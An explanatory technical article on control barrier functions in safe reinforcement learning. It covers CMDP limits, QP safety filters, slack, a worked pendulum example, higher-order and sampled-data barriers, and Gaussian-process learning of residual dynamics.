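# Control barrier functions for safe reinforcement learning, and what tests in stationary environments leave open

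## Safety during learning and the idea of a barrier function

A control barrier function is a mathematical function that a controller can use to work out which actions keep a machine inside a set of safe states. It comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems such as cars and robots. Researchers have since combined it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to prevent accidents during learning.

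### Trial and error on real machines

A car driving toward a wall illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is the information the controller needs, here the car's speed and its distance to the wall. The *action* is what the controller does next, such as how hard it brakes or accelerates. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to what happens, perhaps one point for every second the car is stopped within a metre of the wall. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. It is often a neural network, and during learning its choices are partly random. The program observes the state, acts, collects the reward, and every so often adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

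The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the reward function $r$, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The program looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

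This formula does not forbid hitting the wall. The designer can subtract points for a crash, but the program learns of the penalty only by crashing. Always repeating the best action found so far tends to leave a program stuck with a mediocre policy, so the program has to explore. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) attributes unsafe actions to this need for exploration. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025) identifies the same problem with random exploration and uses barrier functions to override dangerous actions.

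A crash in a simulator does almost no harm, but on hardware it can end the experiment. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a main reason why reinforcement learning had had so little success outside simulation, since a real system would break before the program found a good controller. Training in a simulator and then copying the policy onto the machine helps only partly, because real motion can differ from simulated motion, and a policy that was safe in simulation may be unsafe on the machine.

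### Limiting the average, or forbidding every accident

The standard way to add safety to this frame is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Alongside the reward, the designer defines a cost $c$, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and sets a limit $d$ on its expected total:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t)\right] \le d.$$

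This is a limit on an average. If costs are not discounted and $d$ is 0.01, a car that hits the wall on one trip in a hundred is within the limit. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, warn that many CMDP algorithms bound the expected cost without guaranteeing that any particular run stays safe. Among the best-known algorithms, some enforce the limit by restricting each policy update and others by adjusting a penalty during training, but according to *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) they all constrain an expectation.

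Whether a limit on average cost is adequate depends on what the cost measures. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) accept such a limit for wear or battery use, where a little more or less does no harm. They reject it for collisions with people, since no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They also point out that work on Safety Gymnasium, a common set of test tasks, typically allows a cost of 25.

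An average can also hide reckless behavior in rare situations. If the car skids on one trip in a thousand and the policy then drives it straight into the wall, the average barely changes. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead bounds the expected future cost after every history that can occur, so the policy must also meet the bound after a skid. A chance constraint requires the whole run to stay safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, for some small $\delta$.

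If the designer sets $d$ to zero, the limit on accidents becomes a ban on paper, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if accidents have probability zero. But Wagner and colleagues, who use this zero limit, want the *finished* policy to be safe and assume that training happens in simulation or somewhere else where crashes do no damage. A program that starts with no model of the machine has to learn safety from experience, as Cheng and colleagues stress, and its early experience may include the accidents. To be safe from the first action, the controller needs some knowledge of how the machine moves before it starts, and barrier functions are a way of using that knowledge.

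### The safe set and the barrier condition

The designer begins with a function $h$ that measures the remaining safety margin. The *safe set* contains all states $s$ with $h(s) \ge 0$, and its boundary is where $h(s) = 0$. Any visit to a state outside the safe set is a *violation*. The set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts inside it never leaves. The task is to choose actions that make the set forward invariant.

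Take first a simplified car whose speed the controller can set directly, and let $h$ be the distance to the wall in metres. One could demand that $h$ never decrease. That is certainly safe, but the car could then never approach the wall at all, even from a kilometre away. One could instead demand only that $h$ not decrease once it has reached zero, which would let the car race at full speed until its bumper touches. The control barrier condition lies between these extremes. Writing $\dot h$ for the rate at which $h$ changes, it requires

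$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets small, and not at all at the boundary. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the car may approach at 10 metres per second from 20 metres away, at 2 metres per second from 4 metres, and at the wall it must stand still. The margin then satisfies $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-0.5t}$, which never reaches zero.

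Learning programs usually act in steps, and for them the condition becomes

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1.$$

The *decay rate* $\eta$ is the largest fraction of the remaining margin that the system may use up in one step. If $\eta$ is 0.2, a car 20 metres from the wall must still be at least 16 metres away after one step and 12.8 after two. Repeating the inequality gives $h(s_t) \ge (1-\eta)^t h(s_0)$, so a margin that starts at zero or above never becomes negative. At $\eta = 0$ the margin may never shrink, and at $\eta = 1$ the system may use up the whole margin in one step. The inequality covers only the instants at which the controller acts, so the steps must be short enough that the system cannot become unsafe between them.

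A real car has brakes of limited strength, and for it the plain distance to the wall is a bad choice of $h$. At 20 metres per second and 5 metres from the wall, $h$ is still positive and the crash is already certain. The margin has to include the braking distance:

$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

with $D$ the distance, $v$ the speed and $b$ the strongest possible deceleration. If $b$ is 5 metres per second squared, a car moving at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop, and at a distance of 50 metres its margin is 10. For an acceleration $a$ (negative when braking) the margin changes at the rate $\dot h = -v(1 + a/b)$. Under full braking this is exactly zero, so inside the safe set the car always has an action that satisfies the condition. With $\alpha(h)=0.5h$ again, the car at 50 metres must brake at 3.75 metres per second squared or harder. At 80 metres it may hold its speed, and at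 100 it may still accelerate a little.

That an allowed action always exists is what makes $h$ a *control barrier function* (CBF). In symbols, for every state $s$ in the safe set,

$$\sup_{a}\ \dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha(h(s)),$$

where $a$ ranges over the allowed actions. The discrete-time definition puts the stepwise inequality in its place. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state the resulting theorem for continuous time: if $h$ is a CBF, and its gradient is nowhere zero on the boundary, then any controller that picks only such actions, and whose output does not change too abruptly from one state to the next, keeps the safe set forward invariant. The converse holds too, for closed and bounded safe sets with the same gradient property. If any controller at all can keep the system inside, then $h$ satisfies the condition for some $\alpha$. So the condition is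 not an overcautious one that rules out safe sets a cleverer method could have protected.

Their definition requires a suitable action to exist throughout a larger region that can extend beyond the safe set, so if noise pushes the system out, the same controller drives it back. This recovery is impossible for the braking car, because once it is too close for its speed, no action restores the margin.

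### From verifying a system to steering it

The mathematics behind barrier functions is older than the term. In 1942, Mitio Nagumo gave conditions under which the solutions of a differential equation stay inside a set. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated his German paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. For a set described by $h \ge 0$, the modern version of his theorem requires $\dot h \ge 0$ on the boundary.

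The word "barrier" entered this line of work through verification, which means proving that a finished system is safe. Computing every state a system could reach takes a lot of computation. To avoid this, Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, looked for a function $B$ that is positive on the unsafe states, zero or negative on the starting states, and not increasing wherever it equals zero. The system never reaches the unsafe states because $B$ starts at or below zero and cannot rise above it. The method also covers unknown disturbances, provided the condition that $B$ does not increase at zero holds for all of them.

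The argument also needs the gradient of $B$ to be nonzero on the boundary, an assumption that Prajna and Jadbabaie's first theorem leaves out. Suppose a point moves right along a line at constant speed, from $-1$ toward an unsafe region that begins at $1$, and take $B(x) = x^3$. All the theorem's conditions hold, because the slope of $x^3$ at zero is zero, yet the point enters the unsafe region. Ames and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 overview that one of their earlier papers relied on this assumption without stating it. Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a stricter version of the theorem, which avoids the problem by not allowing $B$ to increase anywhere.

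A certificate of this kind applies to a system whose controller is already fixed. Wieland and Allgöwer (2007), in *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions*, applied the idea to systems with a control input, so that the barrier could be used to choose actions. Their condition amounted to requiring an action with $\dot h \ge 0$, the rule that keeps the car from ever approaching the wall. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada (2014), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, introduced the relaxed form, which let a car close in on the one ahead as long as it slowed its approach near the limit. Keeping a safe distance was a hard constraint, and reaching the driver's preferred speed was a soft one that could be violated when the two conflicted. They used a barrier that grows to infinity at the boundary. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in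 *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, added the version with $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, and Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended the method to discrete time.

Extending barriers from certificates to control made them useful for learning. Training keeps changing the policy, so a safety proof for one version doesn't cover the next, whereas a condition on actions applies whatever the current policy is. Cheng and colleagues applied such a condition by using a small optimization problem, a quadratic program, to correct each action before the machine carries it out.

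### Three meanings of "zero violations"

Papers in this field often report that a method "maintains safety" or has "zero violations". Such phrases can stand for three quite different claims.

Cheng and colleagues state in their abstract that their algorithm maintained safety during the entire learning process, which describes what happened in simulations of a pendulum and a line of cars. The strength of this kind of evidence depends on how many runs were observed. If 300 independent runs of the same system produce no crash, a true crash rate of 1 percent is still just about compatible with the result at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even this calculation is shaky during training, because the policy changes between runs.

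*Violations are improbable under stated assumptions.* Claims of this type are proved, but they give only a probability of staying safe. The same paper by Cheng and colleagues proves that the safe set is forward invariant with probability $1-\delta$ if the statistical estimate of the unknown part of the motion has correct error bounds and a suitable action exists at every safe state. The period that the probability covers is important. If the chance of staying safe is 95 percent in each step, independently of the others, the chance of staying safe for a hundred steps is about 0.6 percent.

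The theorem on control barrier functions and worst-case barrier certificates both show that violations are impossible under stated assumptions. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* covers both worst-case and stochastic proofs. A worst-case proof shows that no trajectory from the given starting states enters the unsafe region, while a stochastic proof puts an upper bound on the probability that a trajectory does.

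The guarantee that a crash is impossible still depends on the theorem's assumptions. The formula assumes the braking car can slow down by 5 metres per second squared, but on a wet road it might manage only 3. At 20 metres per second and 40 metres from the wall, the car is still safe according to the formula, but it now needs almost 67 metres to stop, so it hits the wall. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only cars that can brake at the assumed rate.

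### Stationary, static, dynamic and cluttered environments

The wet road changes the environment's rules of motion, and such a change is easy to confuse with movement within the environment. An environment is *stationary* if its rules of motion, including how other cars or people behave, stay the same over time. The ordinary Markov decision process assumes this because it uses the same transition function at every step. An environment is *static* if its obstacles stay where they are and *dynamic* if they move. It is *cluttered* if several obstacles restrict the action at the same time.

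A scene full of moving cars can therefore be stationary. In the 2014 cruise-control problem of Ames and colleagues, the car ahead drives at a constant speed $v_0$ and the gap changes at the rate $v_0 - v$. The equation for the lead car's motion never changes. Even a lead car that speeds up and slows down leaves the environment stationary if it always reacts to the same situation in the same way, or with the same probabilities. An empty car park that freezes overnight is not stationary, even though nothing in it moves, because the relation between braking and stopping changes. Clutter is separate from both motion and stationarity, since a warehouse with narrow aisles and fixed shelves can be cluttered, static and stationary.

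Guerrier and colleagues observe that in a non-stationary environment, where the rules can change, a program has to keep learning and so keep exploring. The risks of exploration therefore continue after training ends.

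## How the safety filter corrects an action

A policy in training proposes both good and bad actions. A *safety filter* between the policy and the machine checks each one against the barrier condition. It passes allowed actions on unchanged and replaces a forbidden action with the closest allowed one. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) splits the design of such a filter into two phases. The designer works out the barrier function before the machine runs, and the filter then repeats one short calculation at every step during operation.

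### One control step

Suppose that the machine moves according to

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t.$$

Here $f(s)$ is the next state if the action is zero, and the matrix $g(s)$ converts the action into a change in that state. Both can depend on the current state in complicated ways, but doubling the action always doubles its effect. Cheng and colleagues take $f$ and $g$ from a *nominal model*, approximate equations of motion that the designer supplies in advance, and learn the remaining error from data. We assume for now that the model is exact. They also use only barriers of the form $h(s) = p^\top s + q$, a weighted sum of the state's components plus a constant. For instance, to keep an angle $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, the designer uses two barriers, $1-\theta$ and $1+\theta$.

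The policy proposes an action $\hat a$, with any random exploration already in it. The filter predicts the next state, $f(s) + g(s)\hat a$, and evaluates $h$ there. If the result is at least $(1-\eta)h(s)$ and the action is within the machine's limits, the machine carries out $\hat a$. Otherwise the filter solves

$$\min_{a}\ \|a-\hat a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad p^\top\big(f(s)+g(s)a\big)+q \ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s), \qquad a_{\min}\le a\le a_{\max},$$

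where $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the limits of the motors or brakes. This is a *quadratic program* (QP), an optimization with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, and a computer can solve a small one at every step. A curved barrier generally spoils the linearity. As Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, point out, the discrete-time condition is then usually no longer linear in the action.

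Because $h$ depends only on the state, it cannot rank actions directly, so the filter has to predict the next state. He et al. instead propose a barrier that scores state-action pairs. A filter that uses this barrier needs no model while it runs, but the designer first has to obtain the scoring function, which He et al. learn from data.

With a single barrier and no limits on the action, the QP has a closed-form answer. Let $b = g(s)^\top p$, which gives the change in the next value of $h$ per unit of each action component, and let

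$$m = (1-\eta)h(s) - p^\top\big(f(s)+g(s)\hat a\big) - q$$

be the amount by which the proposed action misses the condition. Then, if $b$ is not zero,

$$a = \hat a + \max(0,\,m)\,\frac{b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

The correction has to raise $h$ by $m$, and the shortest vector that does so points along $b$ and has length $m/\|b\|$. If the action is a single number, such as one motor's torque, limits are easy to add because the allowed actions form an interval, and the filter picks the point in it closest to $\hat a$. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a closed-form filter during training, which avoids solving an optimization problem at every simulated step.

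When an action has several components, the "closest" action depends on how the designer measures distance. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes a filter for a wheeled robot that can change its forward speed and turning rate. The filter weights a squared change in speed 100 times as heavily as a squared change in turning rate, so it tends to steer around an obstacle rather than brake when either would work.

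The order of sampling and correction also matters. In Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, the policy draws a random action and the filter then corrects it. One of the re-implementations in OmniSafe instead corrects the average of the policy's action distribution, then draws the random action around that corrected average. The torque sent to the motor can therefore violate the condition that the filter enforced on the average.

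### Why the system stays inside the safe set

Suppose that the QP has a solution at every state in the safe set, and that the system starts at a state with $h(s_0)\ge 0$. The claim is that $h(s_t)\ge 0$ at every later step, and the proof is by induction. If $h(s_t)\ge 0$, then $s_t$ is in the safe set, so the QP has a solution. Any solution satisfies the barrier constraint, which gives

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)\ \ge\ 0,$$

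because $1-\eta$ is never negative. So $s_{t+1}$ is in the safe set as well, and the argument repeats.

This proof does not involve the policy, so a network with random weights gets the same guarantee as a well-trained one. The filter picks the smallest correction only to help the policy perform the task, since any other allowed action would be just as safe.

The proof assumes that the prediction is accurate and that the QP has a solution everywhere in the safe set. If the prediction comes from learned error bounds that hold only with some probability, the conclusion also holds only with some probability. The second assumption is harder to check. A QP is *infeasible* when no allowed action satisfies all its constraints, and Kushwaha and Biron list feasibility among the open problems for filters that treat the barrier as a hard constraint.

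### Slack and the enlarged set

A controller cannot simply stop when its QP is infeasible, because the machine keeps moving. Cheng and colleagues therefore add *slack*, an amount $\varepsilon \ge 0$ by which the action may break the condition, at a high price:

$$\min_{a,\,\varepsilon}\ \|a-\hat a\|^2 + K\varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)h(s_t) - \varepsilon, \qquad a_{\min}\le a\le a_{\max}.$$

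They suggest a penalty $K$ of about $10^{12}$ and note that the exact value hardly matters as long as it is very large. With such a penalty, the filter uses slack only after it has reached the motor's limits. Those limits remain hard constraints because the motor physically can't exceed them.

Slack costs something in the guarantee. Suppose the filter never needs more than some amount $\varepsilon$. Adding $\varepsilon/\eta$ to both sides of the relaxed condition gives

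$$h(s_{t+1}) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\left(h(s_t)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\right).$$

This is the original barrier condition for the shifted function $h + \varepsilon/\eta$. The same induction shows that the system stays in the larger set where $h(s)\ge -\varepsilon/\eta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the margin can fall to $-0.04$ at $\eta = 0.5$ and to $-0.2$ at $\eta = 0.1$. A low decay rate makes the filter stricter inside the safe set, but outside it the condition requires the system to correct only a small fraction of the violation at each step.

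This guarantee holds only if the slack stays below $\varepsilon$ throughout the *enlarged* set, not just the original one, as Cheng and colleagues state in their lemma. At the outer edge, where $h = -\varepsilon/\eta$, the relaxed condition becomes $h(s_{t+1}) \ge -\varepsilon/\eta$, so every state on that edge must have an action that keeps the system from going further out. Slack can move the boundary of the guarantee to one that the system can avoid crossing, but it can't provide a guarantee if no such boundary exists.

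### A pendulum close to its limit

In the pendulum simulation of Cheng and colleagues, a motor has to balance the pendulum upright. The angle $\theta$ is zero at the top, and the safe region is $|\theta|\le 1$ radian, about 57 degrees on either side. Moens, in *Pendulum*, a tutorial that rebuilds this kind of simulator in code, uses a gravity of 10, a time step of 0.05 seconds, and a mass and length of 1. With those values the motion is

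$$\dot\theta_{t+1} = \dot\theta_t + 0.05\,(15\sin\theta_t + 3a_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.05\,\dot\theta_{t+1},$$

where $a$ is the torque. Cheng and colleagues allow torques from $-15$ to $15$. The decay rate in the OmniSafe version is 0.5.

Suppose the pendulum is at 0.9 radians and falling outward at 1 radian per second, and the policy proposes no torque. The margin $h = 1-\theta$ is 0.1, so it must be at least 0.05 after the step, which means the angle can be at most 0.95. Without torque, the next angle would be $0.9 + 0.05 + 0.029 = 0.979$, where the last term comes from gravity. Each unit of torque changes the next angle by 0.0075, so the filter needs a torque of $-0.029/0.0075$, or about $-3.9$, which is well within the motor's range. The motor only has to cancel gravity, because using up half of the margin in 0.05 seconds means moving at 1 radian per second, which is the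 pendulum's current speed.

At higher speeds from the same angle, the picture changes:

| Speed (rad/s) | Torque needed for the condition | Torque applied | Angle after the step (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.9 | −3.9 | 0.950 |
| 3 | −17.2 | −15 | 0.967 |
| 4 | −23.9 | −15 | 1.017 |

At 4 radians per second, the filter would have to cut the speed to 1 in a single step, but the motor can only reduce it to about 2.3. Raising $\eta$ to its maximum of 1 lets the pendulum use its whole margin at once, but this still requires a torque of about $-17.2$, more than the motor can supply. The pendulum therefore leaves the safe region whatever the filter does. The row for 3 radians per second shows that the QP can be infeasible without the pendulum leaving the safe region. The filter needs slack there, but the pendulum is still inside after the step, and the condition can be satisfied again on the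 next one.

In the run that starts at speed 4, the pendulum continues outward to about 1.053 radians before it turns back, even with the motor at full torque. The slack in the first step is 0.067, so the enlarged set would reach to 1.134 radians, and this run stays within it. The lemma of Cheng and colleagues doesn't explain why, because the enlarged set also contains the state in which the pendulum is at 1.13 radians and moving outward at 4 radians per second, and from there it leaves the set. No fixed $\varepsilon$ prevents this as long as the set doesn't limit the speed. From 0.9 radians at a speed of 8, the default maximum in Gym, the toolkit that includes the simulator, the pendulum swings out to about 1.72 radians.

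A limit on the angle is a sensible safety requirement, but it is not a valid control barrier function at every speed. He et al. include this distinction in their definition, which uses one function for the constraint and another for the barrier, and requires the barrier's safe set to lie inside the constraint set. How much smaller the safe set must be depends on the motor. Moens gives the simulator's default torque limit as 2. A motor with that limit could not hold the pendulum still at any angle beyond about 0.41 radians, so at 0.9 radians it could not stop even a pendulum at rest from falling.

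### Barriers that include speed

The braking car needed a margin that included its stopping distance, and the pendulum needs the same. Inside the safe region, the motor can slow an outward swing by at least 32 radians per second squared after gravity has taken its share. For a pendulum moving outward at speed $v$, this suggests

$$h = 1-\theta-\frac{v^2}{64}.$$

At 0.9 radians this allows speeds up to about 2.5. At speed 4 the margin is $-0.15$, so the barrier correctly classifies the state as unsafe before the angle alone would indicate a problem. The simulator updates the speed first and then moves the pendulum at the new speed for the whole step, so full torque can still keep a pendulum at 0.9 radians safe at speeds up to about 3.5, which is higher than the limit for a real pendulum.

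This barrier is curved, but the QP was derived for a linear one, $h = p^\top s+q$, so we can use a linear version such as $h = 1-\theta-cv$. It limits the outward speed to $(1-\theta)/c$. With $c = 0.25$, the pendulum may move at up to 4 radians per second at the top, 2 halfway to the limit and 0.4 at $\theta = 0.9$. In the simulator, the condition then never requires more than about 4.7 units of torque, a third of the motor's maximum. The filter is cautious, however, and slows the pendulum at speeds from which the motor could easily have stopped it.

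A speed term has almost no effect if its weight is too small. The OmniSafe filter for the pendulum uses four barriers, $1\pm\theta\pm 0.01v$. The barrier $1-\theta-0.01v$ still permits a speed of 10 at 0.9 radians. At a speed of 4, it requires a torque of about $-22.8$, hardly better than the $-23.9$ required by a barrier on the angle alone. The code enforces all four barriers at once, and the strictest, $1-\theta+0.01v$, requires about $-25.6$.

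### Higher-order barriers

Choosing the weight by hand works for a pendulum, but control engineers also have a systematic method, which starts from why the angle alone fails. In continuous time the margin $h = 1-\theta$ changes at the rate $\dot h = -\dot\theta$. This rate does not contain the torque, because torque affects the angle only by changing the speed. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) defines the *relative degree* of a function as the number of times one must differentiate it before the action appears. The pendulum's angle has relative degree two, so the ordinary barrier condition does not constrain the torque.

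The discrete-time filter appears to avoid this problem only because the simulator uses the new speed to update the angle, which lets torque change the angle within one step. The effect is 0.0075 radians per unit of torque, and halving the time step would cut it to a quarter. If the simulator used the old speed, the effect would be zero, so $b$ in the closed-form answer would also be zero and no torque could change the next value of $h$.

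A *higher-order barrier* applies the barrier idea twice. The designer defines

$$\psi_1 = \dot h + k_1 h, \qquad \psi_2 = \dot\psi_1 + k_2\psi_1,$$

with positive constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, and the filter enforces $\psi_2\ge 0$, an inequality in which the torque does appear. It keeps $\psi_1$ from becoming negative. As long as $\psi_1 \ge 0$, the rate $\dot h$ is at least $-k_1h$, which is the ordinary barrier condition, so $h$ cannot become negative either. The corresponding theorem in the paper by Liu and colleagues covers any relative degree in the same way. The system must start in a state where $h$ and $\psi_1$ are both at least zero, and this is where the speed limit comes in: for the pendulum, $\psi_1\ge 0$ means that the outward speed is at most $k_1(1-\theta)$. With $k_1 = 4$ this is the same limit as a straight-line barrier with a speed weight of 0.25. At 0.5 radians and a speed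 of 2, and with $k_2$ also equal to 4, the filter allows no torque above about $-5.1$.

The constants must suit the motor. With $k_1 = 10$, the pendulum may pass the top at 10 radians per second, and the filter would then have to slow it by 100 radians per second squared, but the motor can only manage 45. The formal definition of a higher-order barrier excludes such a choice because it requires that, at every state in the set, some action within the motor's limits satisfies the barrier condition. Differentiating the barrier function does not guarantee this property.

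If a filter measures the distance to an obstacle from the centre of a wheeled robot, turning has no immediate effect on that distance, because the centre stays in place when the robot turns on the spot. Sometimes measuring from a different point is enough to fix this. The OmniSafe filter for such a robot measures from a point slightly ahead of the centre, which moves sideways as soon as the robot turns. The filter also adds a buffer around each obstacle.

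### Backup policies

The designer can also define the safe states with a *backup policy*, a fixed emergency rule such as "push back with full torque, then hold the pendulum still". A state counts as safe if the backup policy, starting from there, would keep the system within its limits and bring it to a place where it can stay. The filter allows a proposed action only if the next state passes this test. This removes the problem of infeasibility, because the current state passed the test one step ago and the backup policy's action is therefore always available.

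The filter has to simulate the backup policy into the future for each state it checks, which takes computing time. A worse backup policy also results in a smaller safe set. If the backup rule for the pendulum used only half the available torque, the filter would reject many states from which full torque could still save the pendulum. Some methods therefore train an additional backup policy.

The simulation must reproduce the controller's actual behavior. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) considers a backup policy that updates its action at fixed intervals and holds it in between. If the designer computes the safe set with this stepwise policy, the set is invariant for a controller with the same interval. The barrier function then has a kink at each update, but the theory still applies if the condition holds at almost every instant.

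The best possible backup policy would give the largest possible safe set. He and colleagues describe this set through an optimization that finds, for each state, the future action sequence whose worst moment is least bad. The states where that worst moment is still within the limits form the largest set that any controller could keep invariant. For general nonlinear systems, they write, this set is nearly impossible to compute accurately.

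### Control at discrete instants

A digital controller measures the state, chooses an action and holds it until the next measurement, which is called a zero-order hold. The continuous-time theorem on barrier functions assumes that the condition holds at every instant, so a controller that checks it only at the measurements can fail. Under the condition $\dot h\ge -0.5h$, the simplified car may drive at 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres from the wall. If the controller updates every three seconds, the car holds that speed and hits the wall after two seconds, even though it satisfied the condition when the controller checked.

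The discrete-time condition rules out this crash because it constrains where the car will be at the next update. It does not constrain the motion between updates. For example, a real pendulum might be at 0.99 radians and moving outward at 0.85 radians per second, with a filter that has an exact model of its motion. The angle after 0.05 seconds may be at most 0.995, and a torque of about $-14.2$ achieves that. But before then, the pendulum swings out to about 1.002 radians and comes back. The excursion is tiny here, and it grows with longer steps and faster motion. It does not appear in the simulator, which computes no states between steps.

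Breeden and colleagues repair the condition by adding a safety margin to it. Let $T$ be the length of a step, and let $M\ge 0$ be a bound on how quickly $\dot h$ can fall during it. Their condition, written for safe sets with $h\ge 0$, is

$$\dot h(s_k,a_k)\ \ge\ -\frac{\gamma}{T}\,h(s_k)+\frac{1}{2}TM, \qquad 0<\gamma\le 1.$$

The controller checks it only at the measurement. At a time $\tau$ into the step, $h$ is at least $h(s_k)+\dot h\,\tau-\tfrac12M\tau^2$, and inserting the condition gives

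$$h(\tau)\ \ge\ \left(1-\frac{\gamma\tau}{T}\right)h(s_k)+\frac{1}{2}M\tau(T-\tau).$$

Neither term is negative for any $\tau$ between 0 and $T$, so the system stays safe throughout the step, not only at its ends. For the car driving at constant speed, $M$ is zero, and the condition reduces to a limit on the slope. With three-second steps, the slope can be at most 1/3, which gives the constraint $\dot h\ge -h/3$, so the slope of 0.5 was too steep.

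The added term reduces the usable space. In a strip of width $T^2M/(2\gamma)$ along the boundary, the condition requires the margin to grow. With $M = 10$ metres per second squared, $\gamma = 0.5$ and steps of 0.1 seconds, the strip is 10 centimetres wide. Halving the step reduces the width to 2.5 centimetres. Earlier methods used a bound based on how far the state could move in one step and how sensitive the barrier condition was to that movement. Breeden and colleagues prove that their term is at most half as large as a tightened version of that bound. In simulations of a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation, their conditions let the controller complete tasks that were impossible with the older bound.

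Liu and colleagues extend this kind of margin to higher-order barriers. Their condition becomes the ordinary higher-order one as the time step shrinks to zero. Because tightening several constraints at once makes them more likely to conflict, they add a relaxation variable to each. In their simulations of a wheeled robot, the relaxed version kept the robot safe in cases where standard higher-order barriers failed.

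Other work adapts the idea to harder settings. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) covers the time between measurements for a crane that has uncertain dynamics and must avoid moving obstacles. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) bounds the worst error over each sampling interval for groups of machines, some of which may be adversarial.

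*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions and with a suitably adjusted controller, there is always an update interval short enough for the ordinary condition to ensure safety. In many cases the proof gives a much shorter interval than necessary, because it assumes that the state moves away from its last measured value as fast as possible.

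## How unknown dynamics are learned and bounded

The filter in the examples so far used the exact equations of the pendulum's motion. Cheng and colleagues deliberately gave theirs a wrong model, with a mass and length of 1.4 each, when both are 1 in the simulation. An error this large can cause the filter to let the pendulum leave the safe region. Suppose the pendulum is at 0.8 radians and moving outward at 1 radian per second, and the filter's decay rate is 0.5, so the next angle may be at most 0.9. With the correct equations, the filter would allow an outward torque of up to about 3.1. With the wrong model, which underestimates the motor's effect, it allows about 11.3. If the policy outputs that much, the pendulum ends the step at 0.96 radians with a speed of 3.2, and one step later it is outside the safe region even with the motor pushing back at full torque.

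The filter therefore has to correct its model from data. It also needs a limit on the error that remains after the correction.

### Learning the residual from observed steps

Cheng and colleagues write the true motion as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t + d(s_t),$$

where $f$ and $g$ come from the nominal model and $d$ stands for the *residual dynamics*, everything that the nominal model gets wrong. Let $\hat s_{t+1}$ be the next state that the nominal model predicts for the chosen action. After each step the controller subtracts this prediction from the state that the system actually reached, which gives a sample of the residual:

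$$\hat d(s_t) = s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}.$$

These samples contain measurement noise and cover only the states that the system has visited. A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a regression method that uses the samples to estimate the residual in other states, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. A state with several components, such as angle and speed, has a residual for each, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) trains one GP per component.

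The designer supplies a kernel $\kappa(s,s')$, which expresses how closely related the residuals at two states should be. A common kernel equals 1 when the states coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on a *length-scale*. Let $y$ be the list of measured residuals, $\mathbf K$ the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured states, $\kappa_*$ the list of kernel values between those states and a new state $s$, and $\sigma_n^2$ the noise variance. The estimate and its variance at $s$ are

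$$\mu(s) = \kappa_*^\top(\mathbf K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2(s) = \kappa(s,s)-\kappa_*^\top(\mathbf K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\kappa_*.$$

With a single measurement of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.01, the estimate at the measured state is 0.495 with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a state where the kernel value has fallen to 0.5, the estimate is 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.87. Far from the measured state, the GP's estimate is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as before any data were collected.

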